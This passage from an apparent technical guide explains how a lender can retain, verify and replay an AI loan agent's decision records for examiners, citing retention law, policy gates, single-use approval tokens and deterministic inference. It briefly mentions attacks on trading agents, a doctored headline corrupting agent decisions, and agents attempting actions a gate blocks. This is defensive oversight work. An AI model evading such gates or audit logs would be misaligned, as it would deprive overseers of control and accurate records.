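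Once a lender has notice of an investigation, an enforcement proceeding or a lawsuit under the rule, it must keep the file until the matter ends, even if the normal retention period ends first. A routine question from an examiner may not count as an investigation, but Bank A would be wise to suspend deletion as soon as it receives one.

The rule also covers self-tests, which lenders run to check their own compliance. The lender must keep records of the method, results and any corrective action for 25 months after completing the test. If the reruns with changed debts and postcodes meet the rule's definition of a self-test, Bank A has to keep the altered applications and all 500 results too.

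Even 25 months may be too short. The Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) records that Congress extended the time limit for civil lawsuits from two years to five. The applicant could therefore sue until about March 2030, nearly three years after Bank A may delete the file. Five years is a more sensible period for keeping the full decision record, because deleting it at the first opportunity would save some storage but remove the bank's best defence.

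#### The EU AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out three articles on logs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 12 lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't specify which fields a lender should log. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or signatures.

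These duties take effect in December 2027 for credit assessment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, also exempts most systems already in service by those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. A loan agent launched in 2026 could remain exempt from the logging rules for years, though a vendor that regularly replaces the underlying model would struggle to argue that the design has not changed significantly.

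If the Act had applied to the refusal of 12 March 2025 and the vendor had kept its log for exactly six months, the log would have disappeared in September 2025, 14 months before the examiner arrived. Bank A might still have the application and the letter in its own files, but not the prompts, the results of the tool calls or the blocked first attempt. The examiner would read that debts took up 45% of income but would have no way to find out where the agent got the $1,800.

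Six months is only the minimum. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law requires of them. A lender that deleted its logs after six months could therefore break the Act. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, so a regulator could receive a full description of how the agent was supposed to work long after the logs of what it did have been deleted.

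#### Securities, health and medicines

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers and dealers, not to Bank A's loans. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (2012) requires some records to be kept for six years and others for three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. The easy-access requirement would also suit agent logs, because an examiner with a short deadline can make little use of a log that takes three weeks to restore.

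The rule also covers integrity. According to an SEC FAQ, electronic records once had to be on storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since January 2023, brokers have been able to use a system with an audit trail instead, if the system can recreate an original record after someone changes or deletes it. Neither option requires a hash chain. In one respect, the audit-trail option requires more than a hash chain provides, because a chain reveals that somebody changed a figure but doesn't recover the old one.

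HIPAA's six-year retention requirement covers an organisation's security policies and the documentation that the security rule requires. It isn't clear whether every log of access to patient files counts as such documentation, and HIPAA sets no retention period for medical records themselves, which state law mostly governs. A hospital should therefore base how long it keeps an agent's log on the type of decision the log supports.

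21 CFR Part 11, the US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, has the most direct requirement for tamper-evidence. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted a record and when, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. The organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the record it describes, and other rules set how long that is.

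### Do prompts and reasoning count as records?

A retention period helps only if the law treats an agent's working material as a record. Ren and colleagues conclude that neither Rule 17a-4 nor the AI Act settles whether prompts, retrieved text, changes to memory and reasoning count as records. The broker rules cover a firm's books rather than an agent's internal trace.

Brokers have some grounds for keeping less. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a law firm's summary, explains that the audit-trail requirement covers the records a broker must keep, not drafts the rules don't otherwise require. For example, a broker must protect its daily record of purchases and sales but need not preserve each update during the day. By analogy, an agent's discarded drafts may fall outside the requirement.

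The analogy is weaker when another rule covers something in the draft. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers noted that neither the SEC nor FINRA has retention rules specific to AI. The panel thought existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. A technology company assembled the panel, but the panel's reading is also the cautious one.

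The answer is clearer for a lender, because Regulation B covers any "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". That plainly includes the credit report and the policy passage in the agent's prompts. It probably includes the rest of the prompts too, because the instructions shaped the evaluation. Reasoning text is harder to classify. A language model generates new text based on what it has already written, so the reasoning is an input to the decision as well as a description of it. A bank could argue that the reasoning is a by-product, like an employee's unspoken thoughts, but unlike thoughts it is recorded, at least until the vendor deletes it. Bank A should keep whatever reasoning text it receives. The legal case for keeping a rejected draft of the letter is weaker, since the rule requires a copy of the notice the applicant received, but the draft is worth keeping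 as evidence that a reason was dropped.

Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, a lender with a computerised system does not have to keep a paper copy of a refusal notice if it can regenerate all the pertinent information in time for an examination. A template filled in from stored figures meets that test, but an agent asked to write the letter again may produce different wording or even different reasons, so the bank has to store the text it sent.

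### Erasure and data minimisation

Every extra year of storage is another year in which the applicant's financial data could be stolen or misused. The GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it erased. That right has exceptions, including for data needed to meet a legal obligation or handle legal claims. A European lender can therefore refuse to erase a file that the law requires it to keep, but this doesn't justify keeping everything else about the applicant. The legal obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so an international bank could not cite Regulation B when a customer in Germany asks for erasure, though it might rely on the exception for legal claims.

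Hash chains make erasure harder, because deleting the text of one entry leaves a hash that nobody can check. Engineers have three main remedies.

Redaction works if the software hashes each field separately and builds the chain from those hashes. The bank can then delete an account number, keep its hash and still verify the rest of the entry. However, a hash can reveal a value that is easy to guess. If monthly income is a whole number of dollars below $20,000, a computer can hash all the possibilities and find the match in a fraction of a second. The software should therefore attach a long random number to each value before hashing it, and delete that number when the bank deletes the value.

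Separate storage puts personal data in one database and leaves only case numbers and hashes in the chain, so each can have its own deletion date. US law already requires a similar separation for small-business lending data. The CFPB's rule makes lenders keep some answers apart from the application and bars names, addresses and telephone numbers from the register they retain.

Separation also limits what the agent can read. Regulation B lets a lender keep information it may not use, such as prohibited details that a credit bureau sent unasked. Those details are harmless in a closed file, but an agent that searches old cases for guidance could use them in a new decision. The archive should therefore be closed to the agent for reading as well as writing. Ren and colleagues treat any record that an agent can rewrite, however detailed, as the agent's own account.

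The third remedy is to encrypt each applicant's data with a separate key and include the encrypted version in the chain. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the key. The chain still passes its checks, but nobody can read the data, even in old backups. This only works if every copy of the key is gone and no unencrypted copy of the data survives in a prompt log or an employee's inbox. It also assumes that the encryption will withstand future attacks, and a regulator might not accept unreadable data as erased. Bank A could combine this with separate storage, deleting the encrypted data wherever it can and relying on key destruction for the backups.

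Before destroying a key, the software should check for an investigation or lawsuit. A mistake would permanently destroy evidence the bank had a duty to keep.

### When the vendor holds the records

In the worked example, Bank A probably holds the application and a copy of the letter. The vendor holds the prompts, tool results and gateway log, and the company that hosts the language model may hold reasoning text that neither Bank A nor the vendor has seen. Regulation B requires the lender to keep records, so Bank A can't excuse missing records by pointing to the vendor's deletion schedule.

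Under the AI Act, provider and deployer must each keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control" (text from Osborne Clarke). If the vendor never gives Bank A access to the logs, the bank may have no duty under Article 26 to keep them, but it may also lack evidence. The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. Authorities can also demand the logs directly from the provider.

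Article 25 requires the provider and the companies that supply its models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows fines for breaching this duty. The article doesn't cover the contract between a vendor and a bank that only uses the service, so the bank has to negotiate its own terms.

Securities regulators have also had to deal with records held by outside companies. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) lists the use of third-party recordkeeping services and the prompt production of records among the areas that its 2022 amendments changed. Both belong in a contract for an AI agent. Bank A should ask for:

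- a complete copy of each decision record on the day of the decision, in a documented format
- outside timestamps for the log, and the public keys for checking signatures
- retention for the bank's chosen period, and an immediate stop to deletion when the bank asks for one
- delivery of any record within a fixed number of days, including directly to examiners and auditors
- the same terms from the vendor's suppliers, especially the company that hosts the model
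- notice before the vendor changes what it logs or how long it keeps it
- a full export before the contract ends, followed by deletion of the vendor's copies

The daily copy matters most, because the other rights depend on a vendor that still exists and is willing to cooperate. The AI Act requires member states to arrange for a bankrupt provider's technical documentation to remain available, but that provision doesn't mention logs. With a daily copy, Bank A has to store and protect more personal data itself, but it could answer the examiner even if the vendor had closed in the summer of 2026.

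Bank A should also use these rights before it needs them. If it requests the file for a randomly chosen refusal from 20 months earlier each quarter, and checks the hashes and signatures, it will find a broken archive while there is still time to fix it.

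## Reconstruct a past decision for an examiner

When the examiner asks in November 2026 why Bank A refused the loan, the bank can work through nine steps:

1. Stop anyone from deleting the evidence.
2. Retrieve the complete decision record.
3. Verify that nobody has changed it.
4. Restore the configuration of 12 March 2025.
5. Run the policy gate again on the recorded inputs.
6. Replay the model with the recorded tool results.
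7. Compare the new runs with the original.
8. Explain the differences.
9. Write the finding.

Only the replay needs the original model. Bank A can do everything else with records and ordinary software, even if the vendor has since changed the agent.

### Secure the record

The order to stop deletion, called a hold, comes first, because a scheduled clean-up can run while lawyers are still discussing the examiner's letter. Bank A must send it to the vendor and to the company that hosts the model, since each may have part of the record. Software should then enforce the hold. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs that blocks deletion during a hold, even if an operator tries to force it. The clean-up program checks for holds before each action, so a hold placed partway through a clean-up still works. However, each hold covers a whole registry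 of records. If the vendor kept all three banks' records in one registry, a hold for Bank A would also stop Banks B and C from deleting data that privacy law may require them to delete.

The investigator then uses the decision's identifier to collect entries from the application system, the agent's software, the gateway, the credit bureau and the mail service. The raw log is a safer source than a dashboard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a viewer that hides retries may remove the evidence under dispute. Here, such a viewer would show the letter the gate allowed at 11:21 but not the attempt it blocked at 10:43.

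The investigator should also list what is absent, and why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes evidence that a policy withholds from evidence that nobody captured, and Tallam distinguishes a missing record from an action that never took place. The entry "no memory read or written" is informative if the agent's software logs every use of memory, but an examiner can learn nothing from a blank field.

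Before anyone analyses the files, the investigator makes a working copy and checks the hashes, signatures and outside timestamps.

### Restore the configuration

Khatchadourian writes that a replay has to specify the case, the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the parser (the program that extracts a decision from the model's text), the rule for when the agent stops, and the state of its environment.

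A log can record the wrong configuration. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for Anthropic's models recorded a temperature of zero, the setting for the least random output. The software had never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. Bank A should therefore restore settings from the requests the software sent, not from a configuration file.

The parser can also produce a decision that the model never made. When the parser in those experiments found no permitted decision in the model's text, the software filled in the last option on its list, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from real answers. If Bank A's software did the same and "refuse" was the last option, it would have turned a garbled response into a refusal. The investigator should run the March 2025 parser on the saved output before replaying anything.

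The restored agent must not be able to connect to live systems, or the replay could send the applicant a second refusal letter 20 months after the first. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder reports network connections during a replay but does not block them, so the bank has to block them itself.

### Repeat the gate's decision exactly

Bank A can reproduce part of the decision exactly if the model only proposes actions and a deterministic gate decides whether they go ahead. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control system of this kind, writes the gate as a function of three inputs:

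*d* = Eval(*A*, *P*, *S*)

*A* is the proposed action in a standard form, so that "$1,800" and "1800.00" count as the same amount. *P* is the policy version, *S* is the relevant state at that moment, and *d* is the decision: permit, defer or deny. The gate must always give the same result for the same three inputs. It should therefore not look anything up while it decides, because the same lookup might return a different answer later.

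In this design, human approval does not release an action directly. It changes the state, and the gate then checks the action again. The loan refusal went through the gate twice:

| | 10:43 | 11:21 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send this refusal letter | Send the same letter |
| Policy | Version 7, limit 43% | Version 7, limit 43% |
| State | Debt ratio 45%, no employee review | Debt ratio 45%, employee review at 11:20 |
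| Decision | Defer, "review missing" | Permit |

The examiner can rerun both checks and should get the same results. Neither check involves chance, so a different result means that someone restored the wrong policy, the record is incomplete, or the program that ran in March 2025 was not the one the bank documented.

For each check, *Faramesh* stores the decision, its timestamp, its position in the sequence, the policy version, and hashes of the action and the state. Bank A also has to keep the files from which those hashes were computed. By design, the log doesn't record whether the action was carried out.

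Tallam's five-plane architecture fills that gap. One plane, or layer, decides whether an action may proceed, and the other four enforce the decision on the network, identities, devices and data. The evidence record for each decision has six parts:

- the full chain of people and programs that delegated authority
- the decision
- the policy clauses behind it
- a report from each enforcement layer on whether it carried out its part
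- identifiers that link the record to related ones
- a cryptographic seal

With these, an examiner could trace the letter from Bank A's application system to the loan agent and see whether each layer enforced the decision. But the definition has no separate place for the state, even though Tallam's gate reads it. The two checks in the table differ only in their state, so an examiner could not reproduce both results without it. A builder should add the state from *Faramesh* to Tallam's record.

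The bank must also show that the action it carried out was the one the gate approved. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) handles this with a single-use token. The agent submits its proposal as a form with fixed fields, and a separate control program checks it. If the proposal passes, the program issues a token tied to a hash of that exact proposal. The system that performs the action checks the token, so if the agent changed the recipient after approval, the token would no longer match.

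In the tests described earlier, this design accepted none of 36 unauthorised actions and passed all 8 valid ones. The attacks included altered amounts, expired mandates, missing approvals and reused tokens. For an examiner, the more relevant result is that Gong and colleagues could replay the control decision in all 48 test cases. They could replay none for an agent that acted directly or for one with the rules in its prompt, because neither kept the necessary records. The tests used no live language model, and a check that always runs will block every attack it covers.

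Gong and colleagues also note that this kind of replay shows that a decision followed the recorded policy, but not that the policy was defensible. For the loan refusal, the gate's replay establishes that 45% exceeded the limit in force and that the letter went out only after a review. It does not establish that the applicant really owed $1,800 a month. The gate's permission to send the letter is also not a reason for refusing the loan, and the replay does not explain why the agent proposed a refusal instead of referring the case to an employee, or why it mentioned the credit history.

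### Replay the model with recorded results

To study the agent's part in the decision, the investigator runs the original model with a substitute for each tool. When the agent requests the credit report, the substitute returns the one from 10:41 on 12 March 2025. When it tries to send the letter, the substitute returns the original "review missing" response. If the agent then writes a different letter, the replay should not reuse the employee's approval.

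To replay a decision, the bank needs the full tool results. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder cannot supply a result that it stored only as a hash, so a bank that stores hashes to save space cannot replay those parts of the decision. Some products offer features that only look like a replay. For example, Vispute and Kadam note that the "time-travel" function in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, resumes a run against live systems.

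Suppose that in one replay the agent notices the old date on the $310 car loan and asks the credit bureau whether the loan is still open. The original agent never asked, so the record has no answer. The investigator could respond in several ways:

- **Ask the live system.** The agent would get information from November 2026, and the run would mix two dates.
- **Return nothing.** The agent might take this to mean that no such loan exists, subtract $310 and approve the application.
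- **Have a language model supply a plausible answer.** The bank would be inventing evidence.
- **Stop the run and record the question.** The replay would be incomplete, but everything in it would be genuine.

Stopping is the right default for an examination. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder does this unless the operator chooses a permissive mode.

The investigator can also follow up on the unanswered question by asking the credit bureau what was true on 12 March 2025. If the bureau replies that the applicant paid off the loan on 20 January and that its own entry was out of date, the investigator can supply this answer in a new set of runs, labelled as an experiment with corrected data. Those runs show what the agent might have done if it had asked.

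The bank must report the stopped runs too. Suppose 13 of 20 replays end in a refusal, one ends in a referral to an employee, and six stop at the question about the car loan. Saying that the agent refused in 13 of 14 completed runs would be true but misleading, because it leaves out every run in which the agent questioned the debt figure.

### Compare the runs and explain the differences

The investigator compares the decisions first, then the tool calls with their arguments, and then the stated reasons. Software can help line up the runs. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's comparison tool pairs matching calls, so one changed prompt appears as one change instead of a deletion and an addition. It also reports "the runs differ" separately from "the runs could not be compared". Without that distinction, a missing original could be mistaken for a match.

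Ren and colleagues point out that an auditor who gets a different answer may not know whether to blame random sampling, a new model version or a changed input. The investigator can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time:

| What the investigator sees | What to check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical replays disagree with one another | Repeat them without changes | Random variation in the model |
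| Every replay differs from the original | Model version, prompts, settings and parser | An error in the restored configuration, a changed model, or an unusual original run |
| The agent makes a new call | Whether the missing answer would have mattered | A gap in the original investigation |
| The gate gives a different result | Policy file, state and program version | A faulty record or the wrong version |

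*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes replaying a decision from giving the model the old file and asking why it refused, because the answer to that question is a rationale invented after the event. The agent has no memory of the case, but the employee who approved the letter might remember it, so the investigator should interview that person and record the answers as recollections from November 2026.

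### Write the finding

Every statement in the finding should cite the records behind it and show how firmly they support it. For the loan refusal, the main part could fit in a table:

| Question | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What reason does the record support? | Recorded debts were 45% of income, above the 43% limit | Recalculation and repeated gate check |
| Was the debt figure correct? | No. It included a $310 loan that the applicant had paid off, and the correct ratio was 37.25% | Credit bureau's confirmation |
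| Did an employee review the letter before it went out? | Yes, after the gate blocked the first attempt | Gate log and approval record |
| Would the gate have allowed this refusal with the correct figure? | No | Gate check with debts of $1,490 |
| Did the short credit history influence the agent? | Not established | The agent's own statement only |

The finding should then be that Bank A followed its procedure but refused the applicant because of a wrong figure. The refusal letter gave a factor the bank had considered, but the applicant was within the limit. The bank should offer to reconsider the application, and it should add a check on the age of each debt entry.

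A language model could help draft such findings when there are many cases. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that can read the records but not change them. It would run on a different family of models from the agent under review, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. A person would sign each finding after checking the cited records, not just the summary. They have not yet tested this proposal.

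### When the original model is gone

By November 2026 the model's host may have retired the version that ran in March 2025, or changed it under the same name. Bank A can still secure the record, repeat the gate's decision and correct the debt figure, but it can no longer test how the original model behaved.

Running a newer model on the old file is, in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's words, "a new experiment, not a reproduction". It may still be worth doing, because if the current agent also overlooks the date on the car loan, Bank A has a fault to fix today. But if it notices the date, the bank has learned nothing about why the earlier one missed it. The finding should name both versions and keep these results separate from the evidence about 2025.

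When the host announces a date for retiring a model, Bank A can replay its disputed and marginal cases before then and keep the results. For important decisions, it could use a model with downloadable weights and store a copy, although Khatchadourian cautions that even a fixed random seed does not guarantee identical output on a local machine.

Silent updates are harder to catch. Vispute and Kadam describe replaying a batch of 50 past cases to compare one model with another. Bank A could run a similar batch every week on a model whose name has not changed. If the results shifted suddenly, the bank would have grounds to question the vendor and would know from what date to treat replays with caution.

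### When memory has changed or logs are missing

The agent in the worked example used no memory. If it had, the investigator would need the memory as it stood at 10:40 on 12 March 2025. If every write and deletion was logged, software can rebuild that state by applying the entries in order up to that time. If the vendor kept only the current memory, a replay would include impressions from later applicants, and the bank should not present it as a replay of the March decision.

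If part of the log is missing, the investigator should first ask the credit bureau and the mail service for their own records. Evidence of the agent's permissions can also narrow down what it could have done. Suppose the gateway log from 10:43 to 11:20 is lost, but a surviving record shows that the agent could only read Bank A's applications, order credit reports and send letters. The examiner can rule out a change to the debt limit, but not an extra letter. This inference holds only if every action had to pass through the gateway.

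Tallam formalises the idea that a reconstruction from partial records should include everything the agent did, even if it may also include things the agent did not do. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, the method never left out a real action. By Tallam's definition, the reconstruction should also shrink, or at least not grow, as an auditor finds more records. Tallam reports the reverse, that the reconstruction never shrank. The test therefore supports the claim that the method misses nothing, but not that additional records make the answer more precise.

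#### Recovering authorship from the text

When several agents contribute to one document, the text can carry evidence of which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues report experiments with a method called implicit execution tracing. As each agent generates text, the software slightly shifts its choice of tokens (words or parts of words) in a pattern tied to a secret key. An auditor with the keys later moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against every agent's pattern and looks for the points where the best match changes.

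With four to six agents, the method attributed tokens with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867. When the experimenters removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level attribution was 21.51% to 24.45%, against 0% to 4.17% for other methods. Token accuracy and agent-level attribution are different measures, so the gap between them is not simply a fall in accuracy. But without identifiers the method fails more than three times in four, so an examiner could use it to decide where to look but not to support a finding.

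The method would not help with the refusal at Bank A, where one agent did all the work. The vendor would also have needed to embed the signals in March 2025, because nobody can add them to finished text. Nian and colleagues say the method cannot check whether an action followed policy or repair an altered record. It might help a vendor that uses one agent to analyse credit and another to write letters, but a log of which agent wrote each passage would be simpler and far more reliable.

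### Find the other decisions the fault reached

The error behind the wrong debt figure may have affected other applicants. Suppose the credit bureau had failed to load one car lender's updates since December 2024. An investigator would have to trace the wrong figure back to that failure, then find every decision that used the outdated entries.

In Ren and colleagues' example of the doctored headline, such a search finds both share purchases that relied on it and leaves an unrelated bond trade alone. For Bank A, the forward search has three parts:

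- decisions that used the same applicant's credit report, such as a credit card application
- decisions that used any entry from the same car lender during the period of the failure
- decisions that relied on a memory or summary derived from those entries

The search needs recorded links between each input and each decision. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder stores these links and can list everything downstream of a faulty item. If the faulty item is in memory, the recorder distinguishes the run that wrote it from the runs that read it. It also reports an error when it cannot read a record's links, because an empty result could suggest that the faulty item affected nothing.

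Without recorded links, investigators have to infer the cause from whatever the logs contain. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, on which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Once Bank A has the list, it can run the gate again with corrected figures. Suppose 640 decisions used an entry from this lender, the correction changes the debts in 90 of them, and the debt ratio crosses the limit in 12 of those 90. The bank should review those 12 first. They may include approvals as well as refusals, because the bureau would also have missed new loans. The other 78 still need checking if the agent had any discretion, for example over which applicants to refer to an employee.

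Complaints alone would not reveal all of these cases. Ren and colleagues discuss a study of attacks on trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so a review prompted only by losses would miss many corrupted decisions. An applicant who was wrongly refused may borrow elsewhere instead of complaining.

Ren and colleagues found no study that tested whether a reviewer could use such a search to find a fault and every decision it affected. They suggest planting known faults and counting the affected decisions that the reviewer misses and the unaffected ones that the reviewer flags. A bank could do this by putting an outdated credit report in a test system. Because Banks B and C may have used the same bureau, the vendor should also search their records and report to each bank separately.

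### Nobody can replay a human decision either

A sceptic could say that this holds software to a higher standard than people. If a loan officer had refused the applicant in March 2025, the examiner would have read the file and perhaps interviewed the officer. Nobody would have expected the officer to make the decision again under identical conditions. Regulation B requires accurate reasons and retained records whether a person or software made the decision, and it does not mention replay.

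This is an accurate account of what the law requires. A complete record is also enough to answer most of the examiner's questions about this refusal. The gate log and the approval record show whether Bank A followed its procedure, and the credit bureau can confirm whether the debt figure was correct. A bank with a full record and no replay system would be in a better position than one with a thin record and an impressive replay system.

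But the comparison with a loan officer is incomplete, because an officer can answer questions from memory, however imperfect, whereas an agent can only generate a new explanation. An agent may also handle thousands of applications with the same instructions, so a fault in one decision is more likely to recur in others. Replaying decisions partly makes up for the agent's inability to recall them, and it costs much less than asking many officers to reassess old files.

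Replay is therefore easiest to justify where it takes few resources and is exact. Bank A should be able to repeat every gate decision for as long as it keeps the file. It should replay the model when the cause of a decision is in dispute and the original model version still exists. Requiring a model replay for every past decision would go too far, since it could force the bank to keep an old model available for years after a better one had replaced it.

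## Measure how often a repeated run agrees with the first

Suppose Bank A replays the refusal of 12 March 2025 and the agent refers the applicant to an employee instead. This would be surprising if the agent normally gives the same decision in 99 runs out of 100, but not if it does so in 70. The bank can tell which applies only if it has measured this rate, preferably before launch.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

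A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and then samples, meaning it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 and "refer" 0.1, about one run in ten will produce a referral.

A temperature of zero makes the model always take the most probable token, which should remove the randomness, but not every model accepts the setting. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a customer sends. Some providers have offered a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), now archived, promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs", and Microsoft describes its version as a best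 effort without a guarantee.

Output can vary even at temperature zero, because computers round. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of the additions still matters. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

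The order of addition changes because a server processes several customers' requests in a batch to keep its chips busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. When the request runs alone, the chip splits the work between two processing units and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When three other requests run beside it, both units are already busy, so one of them adds all four numbers in sequence. The two totals can differ in their last digits.

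Thinking Machines Lab identifies this as the main reason that hosted models give different outputs at temperature zero. The batch size changes with the load on the server. In the worked example, traffic from Bank B could therefore change the rounding in Bank A's calculation, although none of Bank B's data enters it. The vendor should be ready to explain this distinction, because an examiner who hears that other clients' requests affected a refusal will reasonably suspect a leak.

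A rounding difference changes the text only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the model gave his birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

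One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model reads its own earlier text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers generated alone with answers generated in changing batches. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the problem is especially pronounced in models that write out long reasoning, and that changing the number or version of the chips can also change the answer. In an agent, a changed token in a tool call may also cause the tool to return different data, which leaves the two runs with different evidence.

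Providers also replace models. OpenAI's *Changelog* records on 24 November 2026 that the company had updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" and would keep doing so regularly. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production instead. A bank that used "chat-latest" could send identical requests a week apart and reach two different models. Finally, a live rerun can differ because the credit report has changed, even if the model behaves identically.

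### What deterministic inference costs

To make a trained model's output deterministic, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42.

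vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that companies use to serve models, now have deterministic modes built on this idea. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page, still labels the feature as beta in November 2026 and lists the models its developers have tested. SGLang also fixes the random choices with a seed, so its mode can repeat an answer at temperatures above zero. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that one prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and a single output in deterministic mode.

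| Measured by | Software | Cost of deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Modified vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang | About 34% slower on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | vLLM | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |

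The teams used different models, chips and workloads, so the table doesn't show that overhead has risen or that it is lower with SGLang than with vLLM.

On a shared server, one client's need for determinism can slow down every client's requests. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which had to be deterministic. SGLang's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

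Two research systems reduce this slowdown. Gond and colleagues' system generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in fixed-size blocks, but only for requests that need determinism. If a token differs, the system returns to the last matching one and continues from there. In the same test of 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues' system pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries during generation. One generation step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 19.4 in vLLM's normal mode and 88.4 in its deterministic mode. This method suits busy servers, because on a quiet one most of the computation goes into dummy entries.

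The existing modes are also less complete than their names suggest. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying how the server processed each request. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's did too with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons of one type. On Gemma 3 4B, both modes had mismatches in every type of test. A different score may not change the text, but a vendor should test the exact model and settings it uses rather than rely on the mode's name.

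The team's own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a computer-checked proof supports the result. The proof rests on stated assumptions and covers one fixed installation on a single chip. It does not guarantee the same bits if the hardware or compiler changes, which is a serious gap for a bank that may need to repeat a run 20 months later.

Deterministic inference would not have helped with the refusal of 12 March 2025, because neither vLLM nor SGLang offered these modes yet. If the bank turned one on for the replays in November 2026, the replays would agree with one another but might all differ from the original, which ran in an ordinary batch. The mode has to be on when the agent makes the decision. Only whoever controls the server can turn it on, so a bank that rents a closed model can't do so itself.

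A bank that hosts its own model and makes a few hundred loan decisions a day could probably afford the extra computing, but it is less clear what the bank would gain. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that runs don't have to be identical as long as they agree on the properties relevant to the process. If the policy gate makes the decision, two differently worded refusals for the same reason may be acceptable. The bank still has to measure whether the runs differ only in wording.

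### How to score agreement

Suppose the loan agent runs three times on the same application, before any policy gate intervenes:

| Run | Tool path | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit report, division, letter | Refuse |
| 2 | Credit report, policy search, division, letter | Refuse |
| 3 | Credit report, division, referral | Refer to an employee |

Decision agreement is the share of runs that give the most common decision, here 2/3. Tool-path agreement is the share that follow the most common tool path, here 1/3 because all three paths differ. If a case has *N* runs and the most common result occurs *m* times, agreement is *m*/*N*. A case is unanimous if all its runs give the same result, and the unanimity rate is the share of cases that are unanimous. The example is not unanimous in either decision or tool path.

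An examiner usually cares about how often reruns agree with the original run. If the original was run 1, one of the two reruns matches its decision and neither matches its path. The original must not count as a match with itself, because that can inflate the score.

Unanimity depends heavily on the number of runs. Khatchadourian illustrates this with a system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time, independently in each run. The probability that *k* runs all agree is:

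0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

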